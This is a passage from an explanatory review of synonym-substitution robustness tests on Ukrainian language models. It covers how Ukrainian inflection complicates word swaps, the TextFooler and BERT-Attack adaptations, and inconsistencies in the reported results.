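A synonym with the right meaning also has to be in the right form. In the English example, "spotless" could replace "perfect" exactly as it appeared in the word list. A Ukrainian adjective has to agree with its noun, and replacing a noun often means changing the words around it.

### Cases, genders and verb forms

Ukrainian nouns have seven cases and two numbers. The case marks the noun's role in the sentence, so the subject is usually in the nominative and the direct object in the accusative. Every noun is masculine, feminine or neuter, and keeps that gender in all its forms. Машина and автомобіль both mean "car", but машина is feminine and автомобіль is masculine. An adjective takes the gender, number and case of its noun.

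| Case | "new car" with машина | "new car" with автомобіль |
|---|---|---|
| Nominative | нова машина | новий автомобіль |
| Genitive | нової машини | нового автомобіля |
| Dative | новій машині | новому автомобілю |
| Accusative | нову машину | новий автомобіль |
| Instrumental | новою машиною | новим автомобілем |
| Locative | новій машині | новому автомобілі |
| Vocative | нова машино | новий автомобілю |
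| Nominative plural | нові машини | нові автомобілі |

Several of these combinations share a spelling, so машина, like книга, has ten distinct forms. Новий has fourteen where English has only "new", leaving aside "newer" and "newest". Starko and Rysin's *VESUM*, a paper on their large electronic dictionary of Ukrainian word forms, gives higher counts of 17 to 19 forms for a typical noun, 27 to 32 for a verb and 32 to 43 for an adjective. They seem to count identical spellings separately when these mark different cases, and they include rare variants such as the poetic зеленая beside the usual зелена ("green").

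Past-tense verbs agree with their subject in gender. "Broke down" is зламався after a masculine noun and зламалася after a feminine one. Most verbs also come in pairs that differ in aspect, with an imperfective verb for an ongoing or repeated action and a perfective one for a completed action. Perfective verbs have no present tense, and the endings that mark the present on an imperfective verb mark the future on a perfective one. Replacing a verb with a synonym of the other aspect can therefore change the tense of a sentence. One headline that Mudryi and Ignatenko tested was В Україну повертається спека ("Heat is returning to Ukraine"). TextFooler replaced both the verb and the noun and produced В Україну вернеться жара ("Heat will return to Ukraine"). Mudryi and Ignatenko list this among the good replacements, and the new headline is grammatical, but it is now a forecast rather than a report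 of current weather.

Numerals determine the case of the noun they count. After "two", "three" and "four" the noun is normally in the nominative plural, as in дві машини ("two cars"), and after "five" it is in the genitive plural, as in п'ять машин. "Two" also has a feminine form, so replacing the feminine noun машина with its masculine synonym автомобіль changes дві машини to два автомобілі. With the digit 2, only the noun would change.

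### How many words one swap changes

Two invented sentences show the consequences. Він купив нову машину means "He bought a new car". Replacing машину with автомобіль forces нову to become новий, which gives Він купив новий автомобіль. In Машина зламалася ("The car broke down"), the same swap forces the verb to change, which gives Автомобіль зламався. In English, "automobile" could replace "car" in both sentences without changing any other word.

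Replacing one noun can change every word in a longer phrase. Моя нова червона машина, яка зламалася ("my new red car, which broke down") becomes мій новий червоний автомобіль, який зламався. In the plural, however, adjectives and past-tense verbs do not mark gender, so the verb stays the same when Машини зламалися becomes Автомобілі зламалися. Present-tense verbs do not mark gender either.

The difficulty of replacing a word depends just as much on its part of speech. Adverbs have no case or gender, so one can usually replace another directly. A new adjective only has to match its noun, and the words around it keep their endings. Replacing a verb can change the ending of its object, because two verbs with the same meaning may require different cases. Опанувати and оволодіти both mean "to master", but "she mastered the language" is Вона опанувала мову with the first verb and Вона оволоділа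 мовою with the second. A test on product reviews, where much of the opinion is in adjectives, should therefore have fewer of these problems than a test that replaces nouns.

These extra changes complicate the limit of $k$ changed words in the definition of an adversarial example. If each swap forces $r$ further changes on average, a limit of $k$ words allows at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{k}{1+r} \right\rfloor$$

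swaps. With $k = 4$, a tester could replace four words in English, where $r$ is close to 0, but only two in Ukrainian sentences where $r = 1$. The Ukrainian model would then face a weaker attack and might look more robust for that reason alone. A percentage limit has the same effect. In Він купив нову машину, one swap changes 25% of the words if the tester counts only the noun, and 50% if the count includes the adjective. A 40% limit would allow the swap under one count and forbid it under the other.

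One alternative is to count only words whose lemma has changed:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{lemma}(w_i) \neq \text{lemma}(w'_i)\big] \leq k$$

Here $w'_i$ is the word at position $i$ in the altered text, and the bracket equals 1 when the two lemmas differ and 0 when they match. Нову and новий share a lemma, so the swap counts as one edit in both languages. But the Ukrainian model still receives a text with two altered words, and either could have changed its answer. To separate the effects, a tester could compare swaps that force changes to other words with swaps that don't, such as replacing машина with another feminine noun.

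A tool that inflects only the swapped word avoids the counting problem but leaves a grammatical error in the sentence. It would produce *Він купив нову автомобіль*, with a feminine adjective before a masculine noun. If the model changes its answer, the tester can't tell whether the synonym or the broken grammar caused the change.

### Looking up the form with pymorphy2

Mudryi and Ignatenko's version of TextFooler uses the free program pymorphy2 to inflect each lemma from the synonym dictionary to match the word it replaces. Korobov (2015) explains in *Morphological Analyzer and Generator for Russian and Ukrainian Languages* that pymorphy2 groups all the forms of a word and labels each form with its features. To inflect a word, it looks for another form in the same group that has the requested features. It stores the inflection patterns instead of every group in full. For машину, it can remove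 the ending -у to get the stem машин-, then add -ою to form the instrumental.

Applied to the invented sentence, the procedure has four steps.

1. Look up машину and find its lemma, машина, and its features: noun, feminine, singular, accusative.
2. Take the lemma автомобіль from the synonym list.
3. Request its accusative singular, which is also автомобіль.
4. Put that form in place of машину and leave the other words alone.

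The third step is difficult when the synonym and the original noun differ in gender. Автомобіль has no feminine form, so a program that searches for one with every feature of машину will find nothing. If the program then discards the synonym, the test covers only nouns of the same gender. If it matches only case and number, it finds a correct form of автомобіль, but the resulting sentence is incorrect. Mudryi and Ignatenko don't specify which features they passed to pymorphy2, but they acknowledge that agreement is imperfect and that some of the altered texts are ungrammatical.

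Number can cause similar trouble, because some nouns exist only in the plural. Ворота ("gate") is one, but its synonym брама has both a singular and a plural. A program replacing the singular брама with ворота would find no singular form to use. If it replaced ворота with брама and kept the plural, it would turn a single gate into several.

Their published examples also include a verb in the wrong tense. A review of a drawing set said Все пахне ("Everything smells"), and the attack changed it to Все смердітиме ("Everything will stink"). The present tense would have been смердить. Perhaps the program set the right person and number but not the tense. The new verb is also far more negative than the original, so the swap would have been poor even in the present tense.

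### Forms with several readings

Many Ukrainian word forms can be analysed in more than one way, and pymorphy2 examines each word without its context. Машини can be the genitive singular or the nominative, accusative or vocative plural. In колір машини ("the colour of the car") it is the genitive singular, so the replacement should be автомобіля. A program that picked one of the plural readings would write колір автомобілі, which is ungrammatical.

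For Russian, pymorphy2 estimates which reading is most likely from a collection of texts in which people have marked the correct analyses. Korobov calculates the probability of a reading as

$$P(\text{tag} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{word}, \text{tag}) + 1}{\text{count}(\text{word}) + B}$$

where a tag is a set of features, such as "noun, feminine, singular, genitive", and $B$ is the number of possible tags for the word. If a form with four possible tags occurred 16 times and had the genitive-singular tag in 12 of them, that tag would get a probability of 13/20, or 0.65. No comparable Ukrainian collection was freely available in 2015, so pymorphy2 gave each of the four tags 0.25. It therefore had no basis for preferring "morning" to "small wound" when it met ранку in the example of the child's sore.

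In that Telegram post, ранку follows від ("since"), which requires the genitive. Ранку can mean "small wound" only in the accusative, so a program that checked the preceding word could have ruled out that meaning.

Korobov expected that even a small annotated collection, or a handmade frequency list, would correct many of the obvious errors. *Creating a POS Gold Standard Corpus of Modern Ukrainian* (Starko and Rysin, 2023) describes such a collection under construction, with a million words from edited texts of 2010 to 2020. Frequencies from it could help with ранку, since "morning" is surely the more common word. They would help less with машини, where the singular and plural readings are both common and can only be told apart from the sentence. *Tools* lists several programs that analyse whole Ukrainian sentences, including Stanza, UDPipe 2 and a spaCy model.

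### Unknown words and the VESUM dictionary

When pymorphy2 doesn't find a word in its dictionary, it guesses the inflection pattern. It first checks for familiar prefixes and for a known word at the end of the unknown one. It can also compare the last letters, from five down to one, with the endings of dictionary words. This usually works because words with the same ending tend to inflect alike. But while most nouns in -ість are feminine, like радість ("joy"), гість ("guest") is masculine. If гість were missing from the dictionary, the program could easily give it feminine endings.

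The Ukrainian dictionary in pymorphy2 comes from an early version of VESUM. In 2015 it held about 2.5 million word forms, and Korobov called the Ukrainian support experimental. VESUM has since grown, and Starko and Rysin (2025), in *An Electronic Ukrainian Dictionary as a Derussification Tool*, report more than 430,000 lemmas and over 6.5 million forms.

In their 2022 tests, Starko and Rysin found that VESUM and its tagging software recognised 99% of the running words in news, 97% in fiction and 95% in Wikipedia. Counting each distinct form only once lowers these figures to 85%, 76% and 47%. Most of the unrecognised forms are names, misspellings, Russian words or foreign words in Latin script, and a synonym dictionary would offer few of these. For ordinary synonyms, missing vocabulary is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than gender and ambiguous forms, at least for a tool that uses a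 recent version of VESUM.

VESUM also labels words as archaic, rare, slang or substandard. A tester could use these labels to remove obsolete entries from a synonym list, which the plain dictionary doesn't allow. The 9,300 words in VESUM that were borrowed or copied from Russian may also be useful, because each comes with recommended Ukrainian replacements. For instance, зарубіжний and закордонний both mean "foreign", and Ukrainians write both. Both are adjectives, so one can replace the other without affecting the noun.

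### Proposals that already fit the sentence

A masked language model outputs words that are already inflected, so the tester doesn't have to inflect them. Mudryi and Ignatenko's adaptation of BERT-Attack takes 128 candidates from XLM-RoBERTa-large and filters them by probability (above 0.04), fastText similarity and lemma (from pymorphy2). It replaces words in order of importance until the target model's answer changes or more than 40% of the words have been replaced.

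The English method left the original word visible while the model proposed replacements, which helped preserve the meaning. It is unclear whether the Ukrainian version does the same. Mudryi and Ignatenko call their procedure "unmasked", but they also refer to candidates for each masked word, and the standard software function they name normally needs a mask. If they did mask the word, only the fastText check connected the replacement to the original, which would help explain how "biscuits" became "milk".

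The swap does show how well the model handles agreement. Печиво ("biscuits") and молоко ("milk") are both neuter, as are the three adjectives that describe the biscuits in the review. In another review, присоска ("suction cup") became камера ("camera"), and both nouns are feminine, as the verb поломалась ("broke") requires. One published swap crosses genders, from уряд ("government", masculine) to влада ("authorities", feminine), but no adjective accompanies the noun and the verb is in the present tense, so nothing else had to change.

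This protection also narrows the test. In Він купив нову ___, the feminine adjective makes автомобіль very unlikely, while машину and unrelated nouns such as квартиру ("flat") are likely. The model would avoid the grammatical error by not proposing the synonym. A tester who wanted автомобіль would also have to change нову.

The same-lemma filter also lets through some swaps that aren't much of a test of synonyms. Dictionaries treat the two members of an aspect pair as separate words, so сподобатися and подобатися ("to like") have different lemmas. One of the ten most frequent successful swaps replaced a form of the first with a form of the second. Another replaced грн, the abbreviation for Ukraine's currency, with the full word гривень.

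### Why one mask favours common words

The English BERT-Attack can search for a replacement made of several subword tokens. Mudryi and Ignatenko tried this for Ukrainian, but even after extensive tuning it rarely produced valid words, so they switched it off. The main reason they give is word endings. Suppose the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits машиною into машин and ою. If the search replaces машин with автомобіл and keeps ою, it produces автомобілою, which is not a word. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching about 2.1 million for a word of three tokens with 128 proposals for each.

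Without the search, one mask stands for exactly one token, so a word that the tokenizer splits can't be proposed, however well it fits. Mudryi and Laba found that the XLM-RoBERTa tokenizer splits ровер, the less common word for "bicycle", into ро and вер. The adapted attack could therefore replace ровер with a single-token word but could never use ровер as a replacement.

Inflection tightens this restriction. XLM-RoBERTa has about 250,000 tokens for some 100 languages, and an adjective like новий would need fourteen of them to cover all its forms. Common forms of common words are the most likely to have their own token, so a synonym might be available in the nominative but not in the instrumental. Mudryi and Laba suspect that the same vocabulary covers Czech better than Ukrainian. If so, the method could offer a wider choice of words in Czech.

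The list of successful swaps fits this explanation. Four of the ten most frequent replaced чудовий ("wonderful"), якісний ("high-quality"), приємний ("pleasant") or гарний ("nice") with the less specific хороший ("good"). TextFooler's list, drawn from the dictionary, contains much rarer words, such as доброякісний and мозолитися. Because the list includes only swaps that worked, it doesn't show everything the model proposed. A reviewer who calls a product "wonderful" is probably happier than one who calls it "good", so a model that lowers the rating after that swap may be right.

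Even if the subword search were restored, the bias would remain, because the probability of a two-token word is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If ро had a probability of 0.2 and вер followed it with a probability of 0.15, ровер would score 0.03 and fall below the 0.04 threshold. A fairer search would adjust for the number of tokens, then check the assembled word against a dictionary such as VESUM.

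### A generator that repairs the whole sentence

To replace машина with автомобіль reliably, a program would have to treat the sentence as a set of connected words. It would need to do the following.

1. Analyse the sentence in context and identify each word's lemma, features and grammatical links, so that it knows that нову describes машину.
2. Check what the synonym brings with it, such as a noun's gender or the case that a verb requires.
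3. Generate the synonym in the right form, taking case from the sentence and gender from the new noun.
4. Correct every word that depends on it, including adjectives, past-tense verbs, some numerals and pronouns in later sentences.
5. Analyse the result again and reject it if any agreement is broken.

If the replacement noun has a different gender, pronouns several sentences later may have to change too. A relative pronoun such as яка ("which") takes its gender and number from the noun but its case from its role in its own clause, so the program can't just copy all the noun's features.

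Parts of such a generator already exist for Ukrainian. The sentence analysers can find the links, and VESUM contains the forms. *A script for the pymorhpy3/pymorphy3-dicts-uk to generate inflections of ngrams*, by dchaplinsky, uses pymorphy3, the successor to pymorphy2, to inflect phrases across cases and genders. A phrase inflector could change "new car" from the nominative to the accusative, but another program would still have to find the phrase in the sentence and correct the verb.

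Mudryi and Laba come closest, using GPT-4o instead of the separate programs. The model is given the whole caption and inflects each synonym to match its grammar, but they describe no separate step for correcting the adjectives and verbs around the noun. In their manual review, 1.2% of replacements had grammatical errors when GPT-4o chose among dictionary synonyms and inflected them, compared with 27.6% when pymorphy3 inflected the synonyms. They also applied the method to Czech, a related language with similar agreement rules. The method covers only nouns, and the task is probably easier in picture captions than in news or political posts because captions are short descriptions of everyday scenes.

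Results from Arabic suggest that language models are less dependable with rare forms. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a lemma and a list of features and asked for the matching form. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 67.0% of the time when short-vowel marks were ignored and 51.9% when they counted. With the marks ignored, it correctly produced 83.9% of the forms that appeared in a large frequency list but 71.1% of those that didn't. When the requested form didn't exist, it recognised this in only 12.5% of cases and otherwise usually invented one.

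These percentages don't apply to Ukrainian sentences, because Arabic words are built differently and a sentence contains clues that a list of features does not. The invented forms are still a reason to check a language model's output against VESUM. A dictionary lookup would catch a non-existent word like автомобілою, but it would miss нову автомобіль, where both words exist and only the combination is wrong. Catching that error would require the sentence analysis in the fifth step.

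## What the first Ukrainian tests measured

The two Ukrainian teams then tested their imperfect replacements on working models. In July 2025, Mudryi and Ignatenko published results for models that assign a label to a text. In November, Mudryi and Laba published results for a model that finds the picture for a caption. The largest drop, 40 points, is in the first study, but only the second includes an English result to compare with the Ukrainian one.

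### Reviews, headlines and Telegram posts

Mudryi and Ignatenko randomly split each of three collections of labelled Ukrainian texts into 80% for training, 10% for checks during training and 10% for the tests.

| Collection | Texts | Average length in words | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews from the online shop Rozetka, Tripadvisor and other sites | about 15,000 | 25.1 | 1 to 5 stars |
| News headlines | about 150,000 | 10.7 | business, news, politics, sport, technology |
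| Telegram posts | about 3,800 | 82.6 | manipulative or not |

The Telegram posts come from a competition on detecting manipulation, such as loaded language or appeals to fear. Competitors had to name the technique and find the passage that used it. Mudryi and Ignatenko reduced this task to a yes-or-no question. The collection mixes Ukrainian and Russian posts, but they put only Ukrainian ones in the test portion.

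Two of the collections have unbalanced labels. About 71% of the reviews have five stars, so a program that always answered "five stars" would score about 71%, and replacing words with synonyms would never change its answer. The trained models scored 76% to 78% on the unaltered reviews. About 67% of the posts are manipulative, and the models scored 80% to 82% on that collection.

Mudryi and Ignatenko trained Ukr-RoBERTa, SBERT and the base version of XLM-RoBERTa on each collection, for nine trained models in all. They expected Ukr-RoBERTa to be the most robust because it was pretrained only on Ukrainian text and should handle Ukrainian word forms best. The base version of XLM-RoBERTa is smaller than the version used to generate replacements.

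### Swapping a single word

The simplest of the three tests changes one word per text. Mudryi and Ignatenko listed the 1,000 most frequent words in the training texts. For each test text, they tried every dictionary synonym of every listed word it contained and kept the one swap that most reduced the model's confidence in the right label. The drops ranged from 2.69 for Ukr-RoBERTa on headlines to 12.63 for the same model on reviews.

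"One word" makes this sound milder than it is, because the test reports the worst of many attempts. Suppose a review contains ten of the common words and each has ten synonyms, so that there are 100 altered versions. If each version had the same independent chance $p$ of changing the answer, a drop of 12.63% would imply

$$1-(1-p)^{100} = 0.1263, \qquad p \approx 0.00135$$

or about one swap in 740. Real swaps are not independent, so the true rate could be quite different, but a writer who happened to pick another word would change the model's answer far less often than the reported drop suggests.

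The unit of these drops is also uncertain. Mudryi and Ignatenko call them relative and altered only texts that the model had labelled correctly, so the figures may be percentages of those texts rather than percentage points of overall accuracy. If so, the largest drop in overall accuracy would be 9.6 points.

### Searching for several words

The other two tests are the adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The table gives all three drops, with TextFooler's figure first in the last two columns.

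| Texts | Model | Accuracy before (%) | Drop, one word | Drop, TextFooler | Drop, BERT-Attack | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Ukr-RoBERTa | 76.28 | 12.63 | 40.27 | 12.97 | 15.8 / 3.7 | 113 / 30 |
| Reviews | XLM-RoBERTa | 77.91 | 9.08 | 28.18 | 10.64 | 14.2 / 4.5 | 127 / 32 |
| Reviews | SBERT | 77.58 | 10.56 | 27.88 | 12.79 | 13.0 / 3.7 | 122 / 31 |
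| Headlines | Ukr-RoBERTa | 98.83 or 88.55 | 2.69 | 15.38 | 19.89 | 18.9 / 15.7 | 51 / 18 |
| Headlines | XLM-RoBERTa | 93.52 | 5.74 | 10.57 | 24.42 | 19.9 / 14.1 | 52 / 17 |
| Headlines | SBERT | 93.46 | 5.22 | 10.79 | 27.03 | 19.1 / 13.9 | 52 / 17 |
| Posts | Ukr-RoBERTa | 81.41 | 5.32 | 33.76 | 23.03 | 11.6 / 5.7 | 343 / 104 |
| Posts | XLM-RoBERTa | 80.10 | 2.83 | 32.72 | 18.58 | 10.6 / 8.1 | 331 / 109 |
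| Posts | SBERT | 81.67 | 7.11 | 36.64 | 24.60 | 10.0 / 4.9 | 334 / 102 |

On reviews and posts, TextFooler lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 26 points, compared with 19 for BERT-Attack, but it also ran the models about three times as often and changed nearly twice the share of words. On reviews, BERT-Attack changed about one word in 25 and lowered scores only slightly more than the one-word test had.

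Mudryi and Ignatenko call the headlines the most robust of the three collections. This is true under TextFooler, but under BERT-Attack, scores on them fell the most. Proper names may explain part of the difference. A synonym dictionary has few substitutes for Польща ("Poland"), but a masked language model can easily produce another country. In one published example, it changed "Poland and France" to "Ukraine and France". Another frequent swap replaced the Lviv region with the Donbas, and a headline about a different place can easily belong to a different category.

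The drop in accuracy on reviews counts every wrong star rating as a full error. Mudryi and Ignatenko print eight altered reviews from the two attacks, and the model's rating moved by one star in seven of them and by two in the eighth. For a rating scale, the average change in stars would be more informative than accuracy, because predicting four stars for a five-star review is a much smaller error than predicting one.

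### A weaker attack than the English one

Ukrainian models look surprisingly robust when these figures are compared with the English ones. English TextFooler overturned about 87% of BERT's correct answers on short film reviews. The Ukrainian version overturned 53% of Ukr-RoBERTa's correct answers on reviews of similar length and 36% for each of the other two models, even though the Ukrainian test had five possible ratings instead of two, which should give an attack more ways to succeed.

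The more likely explanation is that the Ukrainian attack had fewer replacement words to try. The English attack used 166 queries on 20-word reviews. Excluding the queries used to rank the words, it tried about seven replacements per word in the text, while the Ukrainian attack tried about four. The Ukrainian synonym dictionary lacks many words, and the filters reject some of the synonyms it does contain. The models and review collections also differ, so this study can't show whether Ukrainian models are more or less fragile than English ones.

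### Which model held up best

XLM-RoBERTa had the smallest average drop under both attacks, 23.8 and 17.9 points. Mudryi and Ignatenko conclude that it was consistently the most resilient model, but it lost the least in only four of the six comparisons. SBERT lost slightly less on reviews under TextFooler, and Ukr-RoBERTa lost less on headlines under BERT-Attack. Mudryi and Ignatenko attribute XLM-RoBERTa's resilience to its multilingual training and its way of splitting words, but SBERT is also multilingual and belongs to the same family of models.

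Some of these gaps amount to only a few texts. The accuracies for the Telegram posts fit a test set of 382 posts almost exactly. If the set was that size, TextFooler changed 129 of Ukr-RoBERTa's correct answers, 125 of XLM-RoBERTa's and 140 of SBERT's. The difference of four posts between Ukr-RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa is very weak evidence that one model is more robust than the other.

Under TextFooler, Ukr-RoBERTa had the largest average drop, 29.8 points, although a Ukrainian model had been expected to be the most robust. Most of its disadvantage comes from the reviews. Under BERT-Attack, its average drop was 18.6 points, close to XLM-RoBERTa's.

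### Figures that don't fit together

Two tables in the study list Ukr-RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered headlines as 98.83%, and a third lists it as 88.55%. The test portion holds about 15,000 headlines, so chance cannot explain a gap of ten points, and each of the other two models has the same starting accuracy in all three tables. Mudryi and Ignatenko calculated the TextFooler drop from the lower figure and the BERT-Attack drop from the higher one. If 98.83% is right, the TextFooler drop is 25.66 points, not 15.38. If 88.55% is right, the BERT-Attack drop is 9.61 points, not 19.89. Either way, Ukr-RoBERTa is the most affected model on headlines under TextFooler and the least affected under BERT-Attack, but the sizes of its drops are uncertain, and so are the averages that include them.

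The stated query limit also conflicts with the results. Mudryi and Ignatenko write that they stopped each attack at 200 queries or when it had changed 40% of the words, but TextFooler averaged more than 330 queries on the Telegram posts. Perhaps the limit applied only to BERT-Attack, whose averages stay below 110, or perhaps they were thinking of their cap of 200 synonyms per word. This matters to anyone repeating the test, because a real limit of 200 queries would have cut short many of the searches on long posts and reduced the drop.

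### Passing the altered texts to GPT-4o

Mudryi and Ignatenko also tested whether a large chat model would be fooled. They gave GPT-4o altered texts that had already fooled one of the three trained models, along with the originals, rather than attacking it directly. They planned to use 200 texts for every combination of collection, model and attack, which makes 3,600 texts in total, or 600 for each row below.

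| Attack | Texts | Originals correct (%) | Altered correct (%) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Reviews | 44.00 | 29.00 | 15.00 |
| TextFooler | Headlines | 61.83 | 61.00 | 0.83 |
| TextFooler | Posts | 80.00 | 73.12 | 6.88 |
| BERT-Attack | Reviews | 28.83 | 21.00 | 7.83 |
| BERT-Attack | Headlines | 62.83 | 52.00 | 10.83 |
| BERT-Attack | Posts | 71.95 | 64.20 | 7.75 |

In their abstract, Mudryi and Ignatenko report drops of 6.9 to 15.0 but leave out one of their six results. On the headlines altered by TextFooler, GPT-4o got 371 of 600 right before the change and 366 after, which is almost no effect.

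However, a small net drop doesn't prove that the answers stayed the same. The table would look identical if GPT-4o had got 60 headlines newly wrong and 55 newly right. Robustness tests are meant to measure whether answers change, so it would help to know how many did.

Accuracy on the original reviews is low, and it depends on how the texts were selected. GPT-4o had the same task and prompt in both review rows, but it scored 44.00% on one set of unaltered reviews and 28.83% on the other. The only difference is which attack was used to select them. A text whose label can be changed by swapping a word is often borderline to begin with, such as a review that could deserve either four or five stars. These percentages therefore don't show how well GPT-4o rates Ukrainian reviews in general.

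The prompts may have lowered the scores further. One sample answer in the review prompt gives the middle rating to a customer who found the meal "not bad overall" but wanted a sweeter dessert. Real customers are probably more generous, since 71% of the ratings in the collection are five stars. The headline prompt has sample answers for politics, technology and sport but none for business or the vague category "news".

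Selection also affects the drops, and in both directions. As with the English attacks, replacements found on one model probably understate what a direct search on another would do. On the other hand, the test leaves out every text on which the attack failed. Some attacks succeeded because the replacement changed the meaning, and in those cases a different answer from GPT-4o may be correct. If $q$ is the share of texts that fooled the first model, the average drop over the whole collection is

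$$d_{all} = q\,d_{fooled} + (1-q)\,d_{rest}$$

For reviews under TextFooler, $q$ averages about 0.32 over the three models and $d_{fooled}$ is 15 points. If alterations to the remaining reviews did not hurt GPT-4o's performance, the drop over all reviews would be about 4.8 points. Nobody measured $d_{rest}$, so this figure only illustrates how much the selection could matter.

The total of 3,600 texts can't be right either, because no whole number of texts out of 600 gives 73.12%, 71.95% or 64.20%. All three figures are for the Telegram posts, where the attacks had fooled the models too rarely to supply enough texts. On the 382 test posts, TextFooler had fooled the three models 394 times in total and BERT-Attack 253 times. A drop of 7.75 points on some 250 posts would amount to about 20 posts.

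I think GPT-4o had real trouble with the altered reviews, that it had trouble with the altered headlines under only one of the two attacks, and that the size of any drop on ordinary texts is unknown.

### Finding the picture for a caption

Mudryi and Laba tested OpenCLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into vectors in a shared space. To find the picture for a caption, it ranks all the pictures by how close their vectors are to the caption's. Mudryi and Laba checked where the right picture ranked before and after they replaced a noun in the caption.

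Their main measure is HIT@1, the share of captions for which the right picture comes first. HIT@5 is the share for which it is among the first five. The third measure, mean reciprocal rank, gives partial credit for a near miss:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

A caption scores 1 if its picture ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/4 if it ranks fourth. All figures below are percentages.

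| Captions | Ukrainian HIT@1 | Ukrainian HIT@5 | Ukrainian MRR | English HIT@1 | English HIT@5 | English MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 32.1 | 54.3 | 42.6 | 41.6 | 65.7 | 52.7 |
| Dictionary synonyms | 7.6 | 39.3 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 52.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o synonyms | 10.9 | 44.0 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 60.7 | 44.1 |
| Hybrid (dictionary words chosen by GPT-4o) | 16.8 | 49.0 | 31.5 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

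With GPT-4o's synonyms, OpenCLIP lost 21.2 points in Ukrainian and 11.2 in English. It started from a lower score in Ukrainian, so the relative difference is larger. It lost 66% of its correct first hits in Ukrainian and 27% in English. With dictionary synonyms, it lost 76% in Ukrainian and 47% in English.

The correct image usually dropped a few places in the ranking and seldom disappeared from the results. With GPT-4o's synonyms, HIT@5 in Ukrainian fell by only 10.3 points, about half the fall in HIT@1. Someone who looks at a page of search results would notice the loss much less than one would expect from the headline figure.

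The results depended heavily on how the synonyms were made. With the same captions and the same model, HIT@1 ranged from 7.6 to 16.8 across the three Ukrainian methods. The hybrid method, which had also done best in the manual review, lowered the score least. Even so, it reduced OpenCLIP's HIT@1 by 48% in Ukrainian, compared with 27% for GPT-4o's synonyms in English.

### How well the two languages match

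This is much closer to a proper comparison than anything in the first study, which did not test English. One model searches for the same pictures in both languages, the Ukrainian captions are translations of the English ones, and GPT-4o received the same instructions for both. Mudryi and Laba did not search for replacements that exploited OpenCLIP's weaknesses, so the result does not depend on how thorough a search was in each language.

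People wrote the English captions to describe the pictures, while the Ukrainian captions began as machine translation. For *Extension Multi30K*, Saichyshyna, Maksymenko and colleagues (2023) ran the English captions through Google's translator and had eight students and teachers check the output against the pictures. The team corrected about 51% of the sentences. Mudryi and Laba call the captions human-translated, which overstates the human role. Before correction, a "white and tan dog" was translated as a white and suntanned one, with an adjective in the wrong gender. Any such errors that survived would make a caption harder to match even before anyone replaced a word.

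Ukrainian captions are also shorter. Counts by Saichyshyna and colleagues give an average of 8.9 tokens per caption in Ukrainian and 11.5 in English, so one changed noun is about 11% of a Ukrainian caption and 9% of an English one. They attribute the difference to features such as the lack of articles in Ukrainian. If articles account for most of it, captions in the two languages may have about the same number of informative words, and length would matter less than these percentages imply.

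OpenCLIP's lower accuracy in Ukrainian before any disturbance is a bigger concern. Saichyshyna and colleagues had seen a similar gap with another picture-search model, which matched 44.5% of pictures to their English descriptions and 29.55% to the Ukrainian ones. When a model handles a caption poorly, the right picture may rank first by only a narrow margin, so a small disturbance can push it into second place. This could explain part of the larger drop in Ukrainian.

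The English and Ukrainian synonyms may differ in quality. GPT-4o probably knows English synonyms better than Ukrainian ones, and Mudryi and Laba don't report ratings for the English replacements or name the English dictionary. A caption may have several nouns, each with several synonyms, so it can produce several altered versions. Mudryi and Laba don't specify how they combined the scores for these versions. If they kept the worst version of each caption, a language with longer synonym lists would show a larger drop simply because its captions had more versions.

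Mudryi and Laba read the gap as support for their view that performance suffers more in Ukrainian because the language has richer inflection and less training data. The experiment shows that OpenCLIP's performance drops more in Ukrainian with these synonyms, but not how much of the drop comes from inflection, training data, or the quality of the captions and synonyms.

### Training on altered captions

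Mudryi and Laba then tried to fix the weakness. They trained OpenCLIP further on the Ukrainian captions, using the standard method for such models, which moves each caption's vector closer to its own picture's vector and away from those of other pictures. They froze most of the model's layers so that it would keep what it had already learned. In a second run, which they call synonym-augmented fine-tuning, they added altered captions for the same pictures, each with one noun replaced by a synonym from GPT-4o. Each run took about ten hours on a single graphics card.

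| Test captions (Ukrainian) | HIT@1 before | After ordinary captions | After adding altered captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 32.1 | 39.33 | 39.07 |
| Dictionary synonyms | 7.6 | 19.53 | 19.78 |
| GPT-4o synonyms | 10.9 | 23.13 | 25.14 |
| Hybrid | 16.8 | 26.69 | 28.08 |

Training on ordinary Ukrainian captions produced most of the improvement. With GPT-4o's synonyms, HIT@1 rose by 14.2 points, 12.2 of them from unaltered captions alone. Adding the altered captions contributed the other 2.0 points, compared with 1.4 for the hybrid method and 0.25 for the dictionary. The abstract attributes the final figures of 25.1 and 28.1 to synonym training and doesn't mention that ordinary training had already come close to them.

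The extra gain is largest on the kind of synonym the model was trained on. GPT-4o made both the training captions and that set of test captions, so OpenCLIP may partly have learned the words GPT-4o tends to use. The hybrid result is better evidence of a general benefit because its words come from a dictionary. The dictionary result is so small that it might disappear in a repeat with a different random start, and Mudryi and Laba report no such repeats.

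Training also reduced the relative loss. OpenCLIP lost 66% of its first hits to GPT-4o's synonyms before training, 41% after training on ordinary captions, and 36% when altered captions were added. A lack of Ukrainian captions therefore seems to explain a good part of the fragility, at least for this kind of caption. The training and test captions came from the same translated collection, so training on a different source of Ukrainian text might help less. Adding the altered captions barely reduced performance on unaltered ones. Mudryi and Laba repeated the whole procedure in Czech and also found gains.

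### No known results for newer models

As of October 2026 there is no known rerun of either test on a later model, though researchers have tested newer models on Ukrainian in other ways. The *Proceedings of the Fifth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Conference (UNLP 2026)* (2026) include work in which GPT-5.5 graded the difficulty of textbook passages, and a comparison by Karpo and Chernodub of 11 commercial models on correcting grammar, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* tests whether 19 open models can tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one, but doesn't replace words with synonyms. The GPT-4o figures here date from 2025, and the model has had several successors, so they may well overstate the trouble a current model would have.

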